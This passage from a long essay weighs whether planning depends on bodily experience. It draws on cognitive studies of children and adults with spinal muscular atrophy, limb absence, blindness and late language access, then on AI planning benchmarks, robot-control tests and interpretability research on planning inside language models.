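Mix, Schreiber-Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function*, tested German adults with spinal muscular atrophy types II and III. Half of the patients who took a movement test scored 4 or less out of 66. 29 patients did not differ significantly from 19 healthy adults of similar age, sex and education on tests of memory, language, verbal fluency, spatial ability and executive function.

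With so few people, there could still be a real difference. Researchers often express the gap between two groups as a standardised difference, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. The approximate margin of error for such a difference, at the usual 95% level, depends mainly on the size of the groups:

$$\pm\,1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{29}+\frac{1}{19}} \;\approx\; \pm\,0.58$$

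Even if patients and healthy adults in the study had the same average score, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.58 standard deviations in either direction, or nearly 9 points on an IQ scale. A study of this size would detect a true deficit of 0.5 standard deviations only about two times in five. Narrowing the margin to 0.2 would have required about 190 people in each group.

Mix and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance, but they chose it to detect whether adults with SMA did better than healthy people by 0.77 standard deviations, rather than worse, because von Gontard's adolescents had done so well. Matching the groups by education could also have hidden a deficit if SMA had limited both people's education and their thinking. But the patients had a median of 16 years of education, so there is little sign that this happened.

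The same calculation for von Gontard's 96 patients and 104 healthy children gives a margin of about ±0.28, so his study is better evidence against a moderate deficit, at least in general intelligence.

If ordinary embodied experience were necessary for executive function, people who had never walked should barely be able to do the tests, and a study of 48 people would easily detect that. If such experience only helps, the deficit might be small, and this study could have missed it.

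In *Cognitive Impairment in Adult Patients with 5q-Associated Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, Kizina and colleagues (2021) gave 33 patients an IQ test, leaving out the part that depended on fast movement. The group as a whole scored in the normal range, but the 15 people with type II had a small deficit, averaging 90 for working memory and 91 for reasoning about shapes and patterns. A person who scores 90 still does better than about a quarter of the population. Gnazzo and colleagues describe a study of 57 children in which working memory was also a weak point, but there the children with type III, who move more, scored lower than those with type II, so lack of movement does not explain both results.

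Mix and colleagues also found that among the 25 patients with both scores, those who could move less tended to have better executive function (Kendall's tau = −0.36). Ignoring ties, this means that in about 68% of pairs of patients, the one with weaker movement had the better executive function. Mix and colleagues suggest that people who lose movement early adapt by relying more on thinking. But they compared movement with five cognitive abilities, and if there were no real relations and the tests were independent, there would be about a 9% chance of at least one correlation this strong. If early adaptation were the cause, we might also expect executive function to be related to the age at which the disease began, but they found no significant relation.

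Hu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive impairment in Chinese adult patients with type III spinal muscular atrophy*, found the opposite. Their 22 patients had poorer executive function than 20 healthy adults, and those who moved less did worse. In one test, people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the word, which may name a different colour. Having to ignore the word slowed the patients by 17 seconds and the healthy adults by about 10.

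This is weaker evidence for the embodied account than it first appears. Half of Hu's patients developed their first symptoms after the age of eleven, and three quarters at five or later. These patients had already learned to walk and spent years running around, so a lack of early movement cannot explain their difficulties. Hu's patients were also more anxious and depressed than the healthy adults, which can itself slow people down.

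### Children who have never sat up

Children with type I spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) provide a harder test because they have much less experience of moving. Polido and colleagues reviewed nine studies of cognition in SMA. Results were normal in three, above average in some respects in another three, and poor in the remaining three. All three studies with poor results included children with type I.

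Two of these studies are weak evidence. One was a case series of three SMA patients, with no healthy children for comparison. In the other, researchers asked the families of 83 patients how independently the patients managed in daily life. The cognitive score included how well patients expressed themselves, so those who could not speak clearly would lose points however well they could think.

The third study, by Polido and others in 2017, was more careful. Twelve children with type I SMA and 12 healthy children, aged three to nine, matched pairs of pictures by looking at them for two seconds while a camera tracked their eyes. The children with SMA did as well as the healthy children at finding identical pictures, but worse at matching an object to its colour, a capital letter to a small one, or a numeral to the written number. Several of these tasks require knowledge that children usually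 learn at school, so the children with SMA may have lacked teaching rather than reasoning ability. They may also have been less used to the equipment.

Zappa and colleagues got a very different result with 22 untreated children aged 3 to 11. The children had to choose which of six pieces completed a pattern. An examiner pointed to each piece in turn and the child signalled yes or no, if necessary by raising an eyebrow. The test took at least 45 minutes. The median IQ was 120, and nobody scored below 100. The ten most severely affected children, who had never been able to hold up their heads, did as well as the others.

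This is the best evidence that a child can learn to reason without learning to handle objects, but the children were not a random sample. Only 35 of 74 patients met the study's criteria, which excluded children with epilepsy, low blood oxygen or breathing failure. The study also had no healthy control group. Every child had to be able to signal yes or no to be tested, and a child who can raise an eyebrow and get a response has interactive experience. Researchers can't find out how a child would develop without any way to act, because such a child couldn't answer their questions.

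Recent studies of treated children have been less encouraging. Steffens, Weiss and colleagues tested 20 children in Germany who had started treatment in their first year (*Cognitive function in SMA patients with 2 or 3 SMN2 copies*). Biagi and colleagues tested 32 children in Milan who had started treatment after symptoms appeared. Both teams mainly used the Bayley Scales, the same tests of early development that researchers gave the children with powered vehicles.

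| Study | Children | Age at test | Cognitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zappa and colleagues | 22, untreated | 3 to 11 years | Median 120; none below 100 |
| Steffens and colleagues | 20, treated | 2 to 5 years | 11 below 85, including 9 at 70 or less; 3 above 115 |
| Biagi and colleagues | 32, treated | 18 to 30 months | Median 85; 14 below 85 |

In the general population, about 16% of children score below 85. Gnazzo and colleagues found that 29% of another group of 31 treated children, aged nearly six on average, had an intellectual disability. In *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe two children in China with even more severe difficulties, a six-year-old girl and an eight-year-old boy who had IQs of 40 or less both before and after treatment.

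### Why some children with type I have difficulties

A proponent of embodied learning can argue that these children think poorly because they have explored so little. Biagi and colleagues found some support for this. Children with better fine motor skills had higher cognitive scores (a correlation of 0.65). General motor function, measured with a test designed for weak infants, was not significantly related to cognition. Handling toys may therefore matter more for cognition than moving around.

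But fine motor skills correlated even more strongly with language, at 0.75. Something else probably influenced all three, such as how badly the disease had affected each child's brain. Some of the cognitive tasks also required children to reach for or handle objects. The examiners did not mark children down for being slow or clumsy, but a child who couldn't pick something up at all might still fail.

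A serious alternative explanation is that lacking the protein could affect the brain directly, since cells throughout the body make it, including brain cells. Mice with too little of it grow fewer new neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and severely affected mice also have an abnormal cerebellum. Both of Yang's patients had unusual brain scans. Gnazzo and colleagues describe 40 children identified through newborn screening, most of whom received early treatment. Fourteen had below-average cognitive scores at about two and a half, and ten of those had only two copies of SMN2. This fits a direct effect on the brain, but children with fewer copies also tend to move less, so it fits the embodied account too.

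Breathing problems could do further damage. Steffens and colleagues found that children who needed help with breathing or feeding were more likely to have cognitive difficulties. Ventilation itself does not prevent normal development, since all the children in Zappa's study used a ventilator. But a child who needs a ventilator may have been short of oxygen before getting it, and the study excluded such children.

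Lack of speech makes it harder to learn from other people. Yang's two patients could say almost nothing and had no formal schooling, so they had little conversation as well as little movement. Their IQ tests also relied on speech and hand movements, which makes it hard to tell how much they understood.

Drugs for spinal muscular atrophy have changed which children survive to take a test. Before 2016, most infants with severe type I died, and those who reached school age tended to have milder disease or unusually good care. Many who would have died now survive. If these children's brains were more affected from the start, average scores would fall even if the treatment did no harm and movement made no difference.

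Researchers could separate some of these explanations by giving Zappa's adapted test to treated children once they are old enough. If children with low Bayley scores did well, the Bayley test had probably underestimated them. The same study could also measure planning directly. A tower puzzle would suit these children, because the examiner could point to each disc and peg in turn and move the discs for them.

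### Missing arms and injured brains

Most people born without arms can walk and speak normally, but they have never reached for or grasped anything with a hand. Some theorists think we understand another person's movements by simulating them with the parts of our own brain that control the same movements. If they are right, someone who has never had arms should find it hard to understand what other people do with theirs.

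Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza studied five people whose arms were missing or very short from birth in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016). In eight experiments, these participants generally recognised, predicted and remembered arm movements as well as other adults. This is evidence that people can predict actions they have never performed, which matters for planning because many plans depend on what other people will do. But the participants still had plenty of experience of acting, since they had learned a great deal by walking around, and many people without arms become skilled with their feet.

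Cerebral palsy is more common than either condition but harder to interpret, because the injury to the developing brain that limits movement can also impair thinking. Some studies of children with physical disabilities have found that they know less about the layout of places around them. This could be because they have explored less, or because the injury affected the parts of the brain used to remember places. Kristine Stadskleiv and colleagues (2017) found that brain scan findings in people with cerebral palsy were related to their cognitive ability but not to how well they could move. If the injury largely determines both abilities, but in different ways, we can learn little from comparing them about whether movement helps children learn to think.

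### Planning a route without sight

A child born blind receives none of the visual data that LeCun counted when he compared a toddler with a text corpus. She also tends to move later, because she can't see anything to reach for or crawl towards. The psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg followed a group of blind babies in the 1960s and 1970s and found that they crawled late and were nearly a year old before they reached for things they could only hear.

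Blind children can learn to work out a route. In 1981, Barbara Landau, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke described a blind two-year-old called Kelli. They led her from her mother to several places in a room, returning to her mother each time. Kelli could then find her way directly from one of those places to another, although she had never taken that path. She was evidently combining what she knew about separate routes, not just repeating movements she had learned. Researchers have since debated how accurate her paths were and whether sounds helped her.

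Blind children also tend to do at least as well as sighted children on spoken tests of short-term memory, perhaps because they have to remember where things are. These findings count against the idea that planning depends on the quantity of visual data, but not against the embodied account, because Kelli walked, touched things and learned where her movements took her.

### Deaf children who learned a language late

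Vygotsky's theory suggests that deaf children who learn a language late should have trouble with distant goals, so studying them is a way to test it. Most deaf children are born to hearing parents who don't know a sign language, and many of these children understand very little language in their first years. Deaf children of deaf parents usually learn to sign from birth. Researchers can compare the two groups to separate the effects of late language from those of not hearing.

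In *Seeing Voices* (1989), the neurologist Oliver Sacks described Joseph, a deaf eleven-year-old who had only recently begun to learn sign language. Joseph could sort things into categories and solve visual problems, but Sacks thought he lived almost entirely in the present and could not reflect or plan. This was one doctor's impression of one boy, who had also missed years of education.

Botting, Jones and colleagues (2017) provide more systematic evidence in *Nonverbal executive function is mediated by language*. They gave more than a hundred deaf children and a similar number of hearing children tests of executive function that did not require speech, including a tower puzzle. The deaf children did worse overall, even after the researchers adjusted for non-verbal intelligence and speed. Differences in language could explain much of this gap, but differences in executive function could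 not explain the gap in language. When some of the same researchers tested deaf and hearing children again two years later, early vocabulary predicted later executive function, but not the reverse.

Hall, Eigsti and colleagues (2018) found less clear results in *Executive function in deaf children*. They compared hearing children, deaf children who had signed from birth, and deaf children who had little access to language until they received a cochlear implant, a device that lets many deaf people hear speech. Parents reported more everyday difficulties with executive function in the children who got language late. The children who had signed from birth did not have these difficulties, so deafness itself was not the cause. When the children were tested directly, the differences between the groups were not significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. Parents may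 also notice problems that a short test misses, such as forgetting to prepare for the next day.

Children without a shared language can also think beyond the present. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues studied deaf children who could not hear speech and had never met anyone who signed. The children invented their own gesture systems and used them to refer to absent objects and to past and future events, though later and less often than hearing children did. The children still had people to communicate with, and may have learned a good deal from watching them.

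Late access to language therefore seems to hinder executive function, and perhaps planning, but it does not make either impossible. The deaf children had spent years running, climbing and handling things, while most of the children with SMA who did well understood language normally. Each kind of experience may partly make up for a lack of the other. To show that a person can plan without either, researchers would have to find someone who could plan despite growing up with hardly any movement or language. Yang's two patients come closest to having grown up that way, but their poor scores could equally be the result of the disease.

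## How far ahead machines without a body plan in tests and in use

A text-trained model comes close to having plenty of language and no movement at all, a combination no child grows up with. If the embodied account applies to machines, such a model should be bad at reaching distant goals, especially in physical surroundings. The best models now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person two working days. But in a 2026 study, every model that tried to steer a robot dog once around an office corridor failed.

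### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each model then gets six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human working time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

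Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since the fraction equals one half when $t=h$. The parameter $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These two figures give a $\beta$ of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks that take people about two minutes. An employer could not count on it to finish a five-hour task.

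| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The time horizon doubled about eight times in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview. The latest values are very uncertain because METR has few tasks that long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It described its June figures for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust.

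The trend is more reliable than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could lengthen or shorten every time horizon by a factor of 2.3.

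However, equal multiples on this scale are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute ones. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

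METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a program can score all of them, that none involves other agents, and that mistakes have severe consequences in few of them. METR acknowledges these limits and adds that the human completion times it uses are those of newcomers to a project, who work more slowly than people who know it.

In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

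Figures from daily work are lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks at the company on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. That suggests a 50% time horizon of two or three hours on OpenAI's own work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. Both figures can be right, because they measure different tasks.

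### Fewer mistakes or a longer view

A longer time horizon does not have to come from a longer planning horizon. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and cannot recover from a mistake. The number of steps $n$ by which half of its attempts have failed is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, half its attempts will have failed by about step 69. Raising that chance to 99.9% delays this until about step 693, although the agent may still be considering only one step at a time.

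Recovering from mistakes has the same effect. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it again fails on only 0.1% of steps. Such repairs are easy in programming, because a computer often reports an error as soon as the program runs. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) fits this explanation, since it found that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than with individual steps.

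But some tasks must be hard for reasons other than their length. If Claude Opus 4.5 had the same risk of failure in every minute's worth of work, its 50% time horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% time horizon of about 93 minutes, but its actual 80% time horizon is 27 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed may require better planning, or just a piece of knowledge it lacks.

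Models also do little of this work by planning it internally all at once. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, and GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of only about three minutes. When a model is allowed to write, it may work out a plan first or just try one line of code at a time.

### Puzzles, unfamiliar games and a simulated shop

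PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, asks for the whole plan in advance, so the model can't repair it as it goes. GPT-4 solved about a third of the benchmark's best-known puzzles, which involve rearranging stacks of blocks. When the researchers replaced verbs such as "stack" with unrelated ones such as "overcome" but kept the rules the same, GPT-4 solved almost none.

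*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The model solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones, but only 24% of a set of larger puzzles that needed 20 to 40 steps. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a conventional program that searches for plans. Disguising the problems still hurt GPT-5's performance, but less than it hurt that of earlier models.

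The disguise helps separate planning from inherited experience. A model trained on many descriptions of people stacking things can draw on them in the ordinary puzzles, but it has to work from the stated rules to "overcome" one object with another. It may still have inherited general methods of reasoning from text.

Unlike PlanBench, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small on-screen games from the ARC Prize Foundation, does not give the player the rules. A player has to press buttons to discover what they do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored 62.7% in September with the Standard harness, a scaffold meant to be neutral between companies. It scored 99.9% on the same day with another scaffold, the Provider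 Adapter harness.

Only the lower figure is suitable for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because the higher one relied on features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context during a game. The model was the same in both setups, so much of the gap probably came from the Standard harness lacking a good way to keep track of earlier events. In both setups, Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games by acting, without a body.

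Simulated businesses test whether a model can pursue one goal for much longer. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But in some runs, even good models misread a delivery date, treated the business as having failed and never recovered.

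Andon Labs later made a harder version that lasts a simulated year. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000. Making a profit for a year shows that a model can stick to a goal, which is part of agency, but it doesn't require long-range planning. A shopkeeper can do it by restocking whatever has run out, without thinking more than a week ahead.

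In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong as tasks get longer, using more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions that would complete it, so an eight-step purchase would not count as a long task even if an agent wasted 50 actions on it. They gradually lengthened tasks in four areas: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

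On longer tasks, planning errors and memory failures made up a larger share of the failures. An agent might delete a database backup before it had finished copying the data, or forget a restriction it had been given at the start. The number of steps agents could handle also differed by area, with web agents handling more than robot agents. Wang and colleagues describe a robot agent that could reliably move one block but failed completely when a task needed three steps. Accumulated mistakes would not explain that, because an agent that succeeds at 95% of single steps should complete three in a row about 86% of the time.

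The classification is less certain than it might seem from the number of attempts. A language model assigned most of the causes, and the researchers compared its judgements with human ones on only 40 attempts. The human annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

### Household chores and building blocks

A defender of the embodied account would expect agents to fail at robot tasks first. In *When Robots Do the Chores*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of task on a larger scale with LongAct, a set of 300 chores in simulated houses. A typical instruction is to prepare a desk for studying by bringing a laptop, a mug of pens and a cup of coffee and turning on the lamp. Each chore has about nine goals. People need more than 500 steps to complete one, and agents often take more than 2,000.

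The agents chose from simple commands, such as moving ahead, turning, picking something up or opening it, instead of controlling a robot's joints. The simulator also supplied the distance to objects and the boundaries between them. Failures therefore mostly reflect difficulties with searching, remembering and putting steps in order.

GPT-5, the best model, met 59% of the goal conditions, compared with 93% for people. It completed 16% of the chores in full. This 16% is not comparable with the human 93%, because completing a chore requires meeting all of its conditions. If each chore had nine independent conditions and people had a 93% chance of meeting each one, they would complete only about half of the chores.

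Without a specialized scaffold, a small model met 0.74% of the conditions and a larger one met 6.1%. Zhu and colleagues then added scaffold software that splits the instruction into goals, maps the objects the agent has seen, stores lessons from past mistakes and checks each action. The same models rose to 25% and 51%. Neither had gained any bodily experience beforehand, so the improvement came from software that engineers supplied. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find the same pattern more widely, but consider it unresolved how much of an agent's ability lies in the model and how much in the scaffold.

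LongAct mainly requires an agent to apply what it knows about houses. Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2025) designed the tasks in *BuilderBench* to be solvable only by experimenting. In its 51 tasks, an agent uses a simulated robot arm to build structures out of cubes, and the agent's designers decide how many attempts it gets.

One structure is a T made of three cubes, with two side by side on top of one. Each cube is 4 cm wide, so the centres of the two upper cubes lie 2 cm to either side of the middle, exactly above the edges of the lower cube, and the upper cubes slide off. If the agent turns the lower cube by 45 degrees, its corners reach 2.8 cm from the middle and support both upper cubes beneath their centres. A child who fiddled with the blocks might find this solution by accident.

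GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash managed most of the easy tasks but failed the hard ones. Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach describe in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* how Claude Opus 4.6 tried to build the T. It had three attempts and could take notes between them, but it kept putting the upper cubes in the same place on the chance that they would hold each other up. In another task, where the arm had to hold two stacked cubes in mid-air, the model suggested there might be an invisible platform, even though the cubes had already come to rest on the ground.

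The agents almost always tried to solve the task at once and rarely acted just to see what would happen. Ghugare and colleagues consider this lack of exploration the main obstacle. They also saw planning failures. For example, agents tried to put a cube where there already was one, though they could have predicted from the coordinates they had that this would fail.

These results are among the best evidence for the embodied account, but they are limited. Each model had only one run per task, and three attempts are very few compared with a child's years of playing with blocks. The models also received the positions as text, although they solved easy tasks with up to nine cubes that way. Reinforcement-learning programs that started with no knowledge and learned only by moving the simulated arm also failed the hard tasks, so having a body to practise with was not enough.

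### Language models in control of robots

The most direct test is Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which connected twelve language models, half of them versions of Claude, to simulated robots and tried a few on a real robot dog. The tests varied how much of the movement a model had to work out.

| What the model controlled | Result |
|---|---|
| Joints of a humanoid robot lying on the ground | No model ever got it to stand up |
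| Each movement of a robot arm in a kitchen | 0 to 5.5% of tasks completed |
| The same, with a pointer that reports what and how far away an object is | 32% for Claude Mythos Preview on ten tasks, up from 6% |
| Direction and speed of a robot dog that can already walk | 54 points out of 100 for Claude Mythos Preview over eleven navigation tasks |

The researchers paused the simulation while the model was thinking, so slow reactions do not explain its failures with the humanoid. But people do not consciously set the force in each joint, because practice since infancy has made this automatic. A fairer comparison gives the model a controller that has already learned to walk or grasp, and the models did much better with one. Part of what people get from years of movement may therefore be a skill that a machine can obtain separately.

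One of the navigation tasks closely fits the definition of planning. The model was given a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write all the robot dog's commands before the dog set off, with no camera feedback for correcting the route along the way. Most models struggled at first but improved with practice. Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run. On a longer and harder course, neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 reached the end, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a particular sequence and were not yet general planners.

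That conclusion may be too strong. The model must estimate how far the dog goes in response to each command, and its errors add up. A dog that starts 5 degrees off course is almost 90 cm from its intended path after 10 metres. A blindfolded person with a good plan would also walk into the wall. The task therefore tests both planning and knowledge of how this body moves, which is exactly the knowledge that a planner gets from experience, according to the embodied account.

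Berman and colleagues asked the models to take a real robot dog once around an office corridor. The robot could see, but no model succeeded with any of the aids the researchers tried. Models walked past openings, proceeded as if they had turned when they had not, and ended up going back the way they came. In simulation, telling a model which way it was facing helped more than almost any extra picture. The main difficulty seems to have been keeping track of where the robot was, which even a good plan depends on.

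In another experiment, the researchers deleted most of the record of what each model had seen and done earlier in a kitchen task. Only one model did significantly worse. The models may not build up an understanding of the task as they go, but the current picture in these kitchens shows nearly everything that matters, so a person might not need to remember much either.

### How defenders of embodiment can answer

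LAMA, the conventional program that GPT-5 matched, is a counterexample to the machine claim as it stands. It finds plans with many steps, yet it has no body, past experience or store of human text. A defender can reply that people gave it the rules, as they did with AlphaZero, and that learning such rules from the world is the hard part. This reply is reasonable, but it limits the claim to agents that have to learn their own world model.

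Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 counts against that narrower claim if the claim requires experience gained through a body, because Astra had to discover how each game worked without one. The result does not refute a claim that requires only interactive experience, which Astra had, as does a chess program that has played many games. A defender can add that people designed the games for other people, so a model may have learned much of what it needs from text.

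Long software tasks are weaker counterexamples, because programmers have written down so much of what they do. If models inherit experience from human writing, we would expect them to do well at coding and badly at placing a cube on a corner, as they do in these tests. But differences in training could explain the same pattern more simply. Companies can train models on huge numbers of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, and they have given most of these models little or no practice with robots. The poor results on METR's judgement tasks favour this simpler explanation, because models are also bad at designing useful tests of AI systems, which requires no body but cannot be checked automatically.

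The practical claim has more support. People did better than the best agent on household chores and took a fraction of the steps. A controller trained specifically to move a robot arm completed more of the standard kitchen tasks alone than with any language model supervising it. But on three new tasks that the controller always failed, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of attempts by overriding it. Knowledge from text can evidently make up for some gaps in a robot's own training. None of these tests compared otherwise identical models with and without embodied experience, so they cannot measure how much that experience helps.

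## Explanations of how language models plan, and the evidence from inside them

Test results show which tasks a model can finish, but rarely how it finishes them. Two models may both build a working website, one by looking ahead and the other by following a tutorial it had read. This difference matters to the question of whether planning requires embodiment, because a model that copies human plans depends more directly on human experience than one that works out consequences itself. Researchers can partly tell these explanations apart by reading the numbers inside a model while it works and by changing them to see how its behavior changes.

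### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that models reuse plans written by people. Their training text includes many manuals, recipes and accounts of projects. A model asked to plan a wedding can combine wedding plans from that text and insert the right names. The steps come in a sensible order because the people who wrote them had learned, sometimes from mistakes, to book the venue before printing the invitations.

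Another explanation is that language models look ahead using a world model. A model can better predict how a story continues if it represents the situation the story describes and how that situation will change. A model that can predict what follows from an action can also compare several actions before choosing one.

The third explanation is practice, which resembles a toddler's except that the model has no body. After a model has learned from text, companies let it attempt long tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and check the results automatically. Reinforcement learning then makes whatever the model did in its successful attempts more likely. Attempts in which it gives up receive no reward, so it learns to persist and to correct itself.

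Finally, the scaffold may account for much of an agent's ability to complete long tasks. It stores the goal, the finished steps and the results, and includes them in the model's input at each call. A model with a short planning horizon can then complete a long task, much as a nurse starting a night shift can continue a treatment from the patient's chart.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would refute it as the main explanation |
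|---|---|---|
| Reused plans | Success on tasks that people have often described, and failure when the same task looks unfamiliar | Success on long tasks with new rules that resemble nothing in the training text |
| Look-ahead in a world model | A representation of future events that forms before the model acts and influences the action | No such representation, or one that researchers can change without affecting the action |
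| Practice | Better results on long tasks after reinforcement learning, although the model has read nothing new | Equally good results before this training |
| Scaffold | Much worse results without stored notes, and better results when the same model gets a better scaffold | Similar results with or without the scaffold |

The test results described earlier support each of these explanations to some extent. Models do worse on PlanBench puzzles when the puzzles are disguised, as the reuse explanation predicts. But GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, which is hard to explain by reuse unless the reused plan is as general as "press each button and note what changes". Its score depended heavily on the scaffold. In the simulated kitchens, by contrast, deleting the record of earlier events made little difference to most models.

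The explanations can also all apply to one task. Suppose an agent has to move a museum's catalogue to a new database. It knows from text to make a backup first. Its world model predicts that copying records while the staff are editing them will lose some changes, so it waits until evening. When the copying fails halfway, it reads the error message and tries again, as it learned to do through practice. The scaffold keeps a list of the records the agent has already moved.

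### A rhyme chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets, to find out whether it looks ahead. A language model produces each word through many layers of arithmetic, and a single number in those layers may contribute to several unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore trained a second model to imitate these calculations using 30 million "features". Most features are inactive at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. The researchers could then trace which features activated which others.

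Researchers gave Claude a first line that ended in "grab it", and it replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line, whereas a model that improvised would look for a rhyme only when it got to the end. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like", which sets up the comparison.

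The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers tested this explanation by altering the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they added features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. Claude ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time, and often changed the rest of the line so that the ending made sense. In the carrot poem, such changes affected the rhyme only when made at the line break.

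This is good evidence that a language model can choose words to lead to a later word it has planned, although its plan covered only one line of verse. It doesn't show how often models do this. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also found planning-like reasoning alongside shortcuts. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude worked out "Texas" and then "Austin", but it also had a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

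Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning as representing a later word in a way that causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They argue that researchers should therefore do more than show that a later word can be predicted from the model's internal state. The later outputs of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 can be predicted that way, even though the model isn't planning.

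One study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should write "an" before it. The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Suppressing features for the planned word made the models worse at these cases. When a model had failed, multiplying the activity of those features by five often corrected its answer.

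This plan extends only one word past the next one. The larger models could also complete a rhyming couplet more than half the time, but they seldom chose words earlier in the line to prepare for the rhyme.

Researchers disagree about how common longer plans are. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from models' internal states at the line break. This worked in three families of models, and more clearly in larger ones, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on this information. *What's the plan?* reports that researchers can change the rhyme by altering the internal state of many models. These results may be compatible, because a model can respond to a strong signal that researchers add without normally producing one strong enough to guide its own writing.

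Models also seem to look further ahead in some tasks than in others. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found this across artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary text. The models it studied kept some information about correct continuations they did not produce, but relied most on recent calculations. None of these studies covers plans that a model writes out in words before acting, though the newest models may do most of their planning this way.

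### Look-ahead in networks that play games

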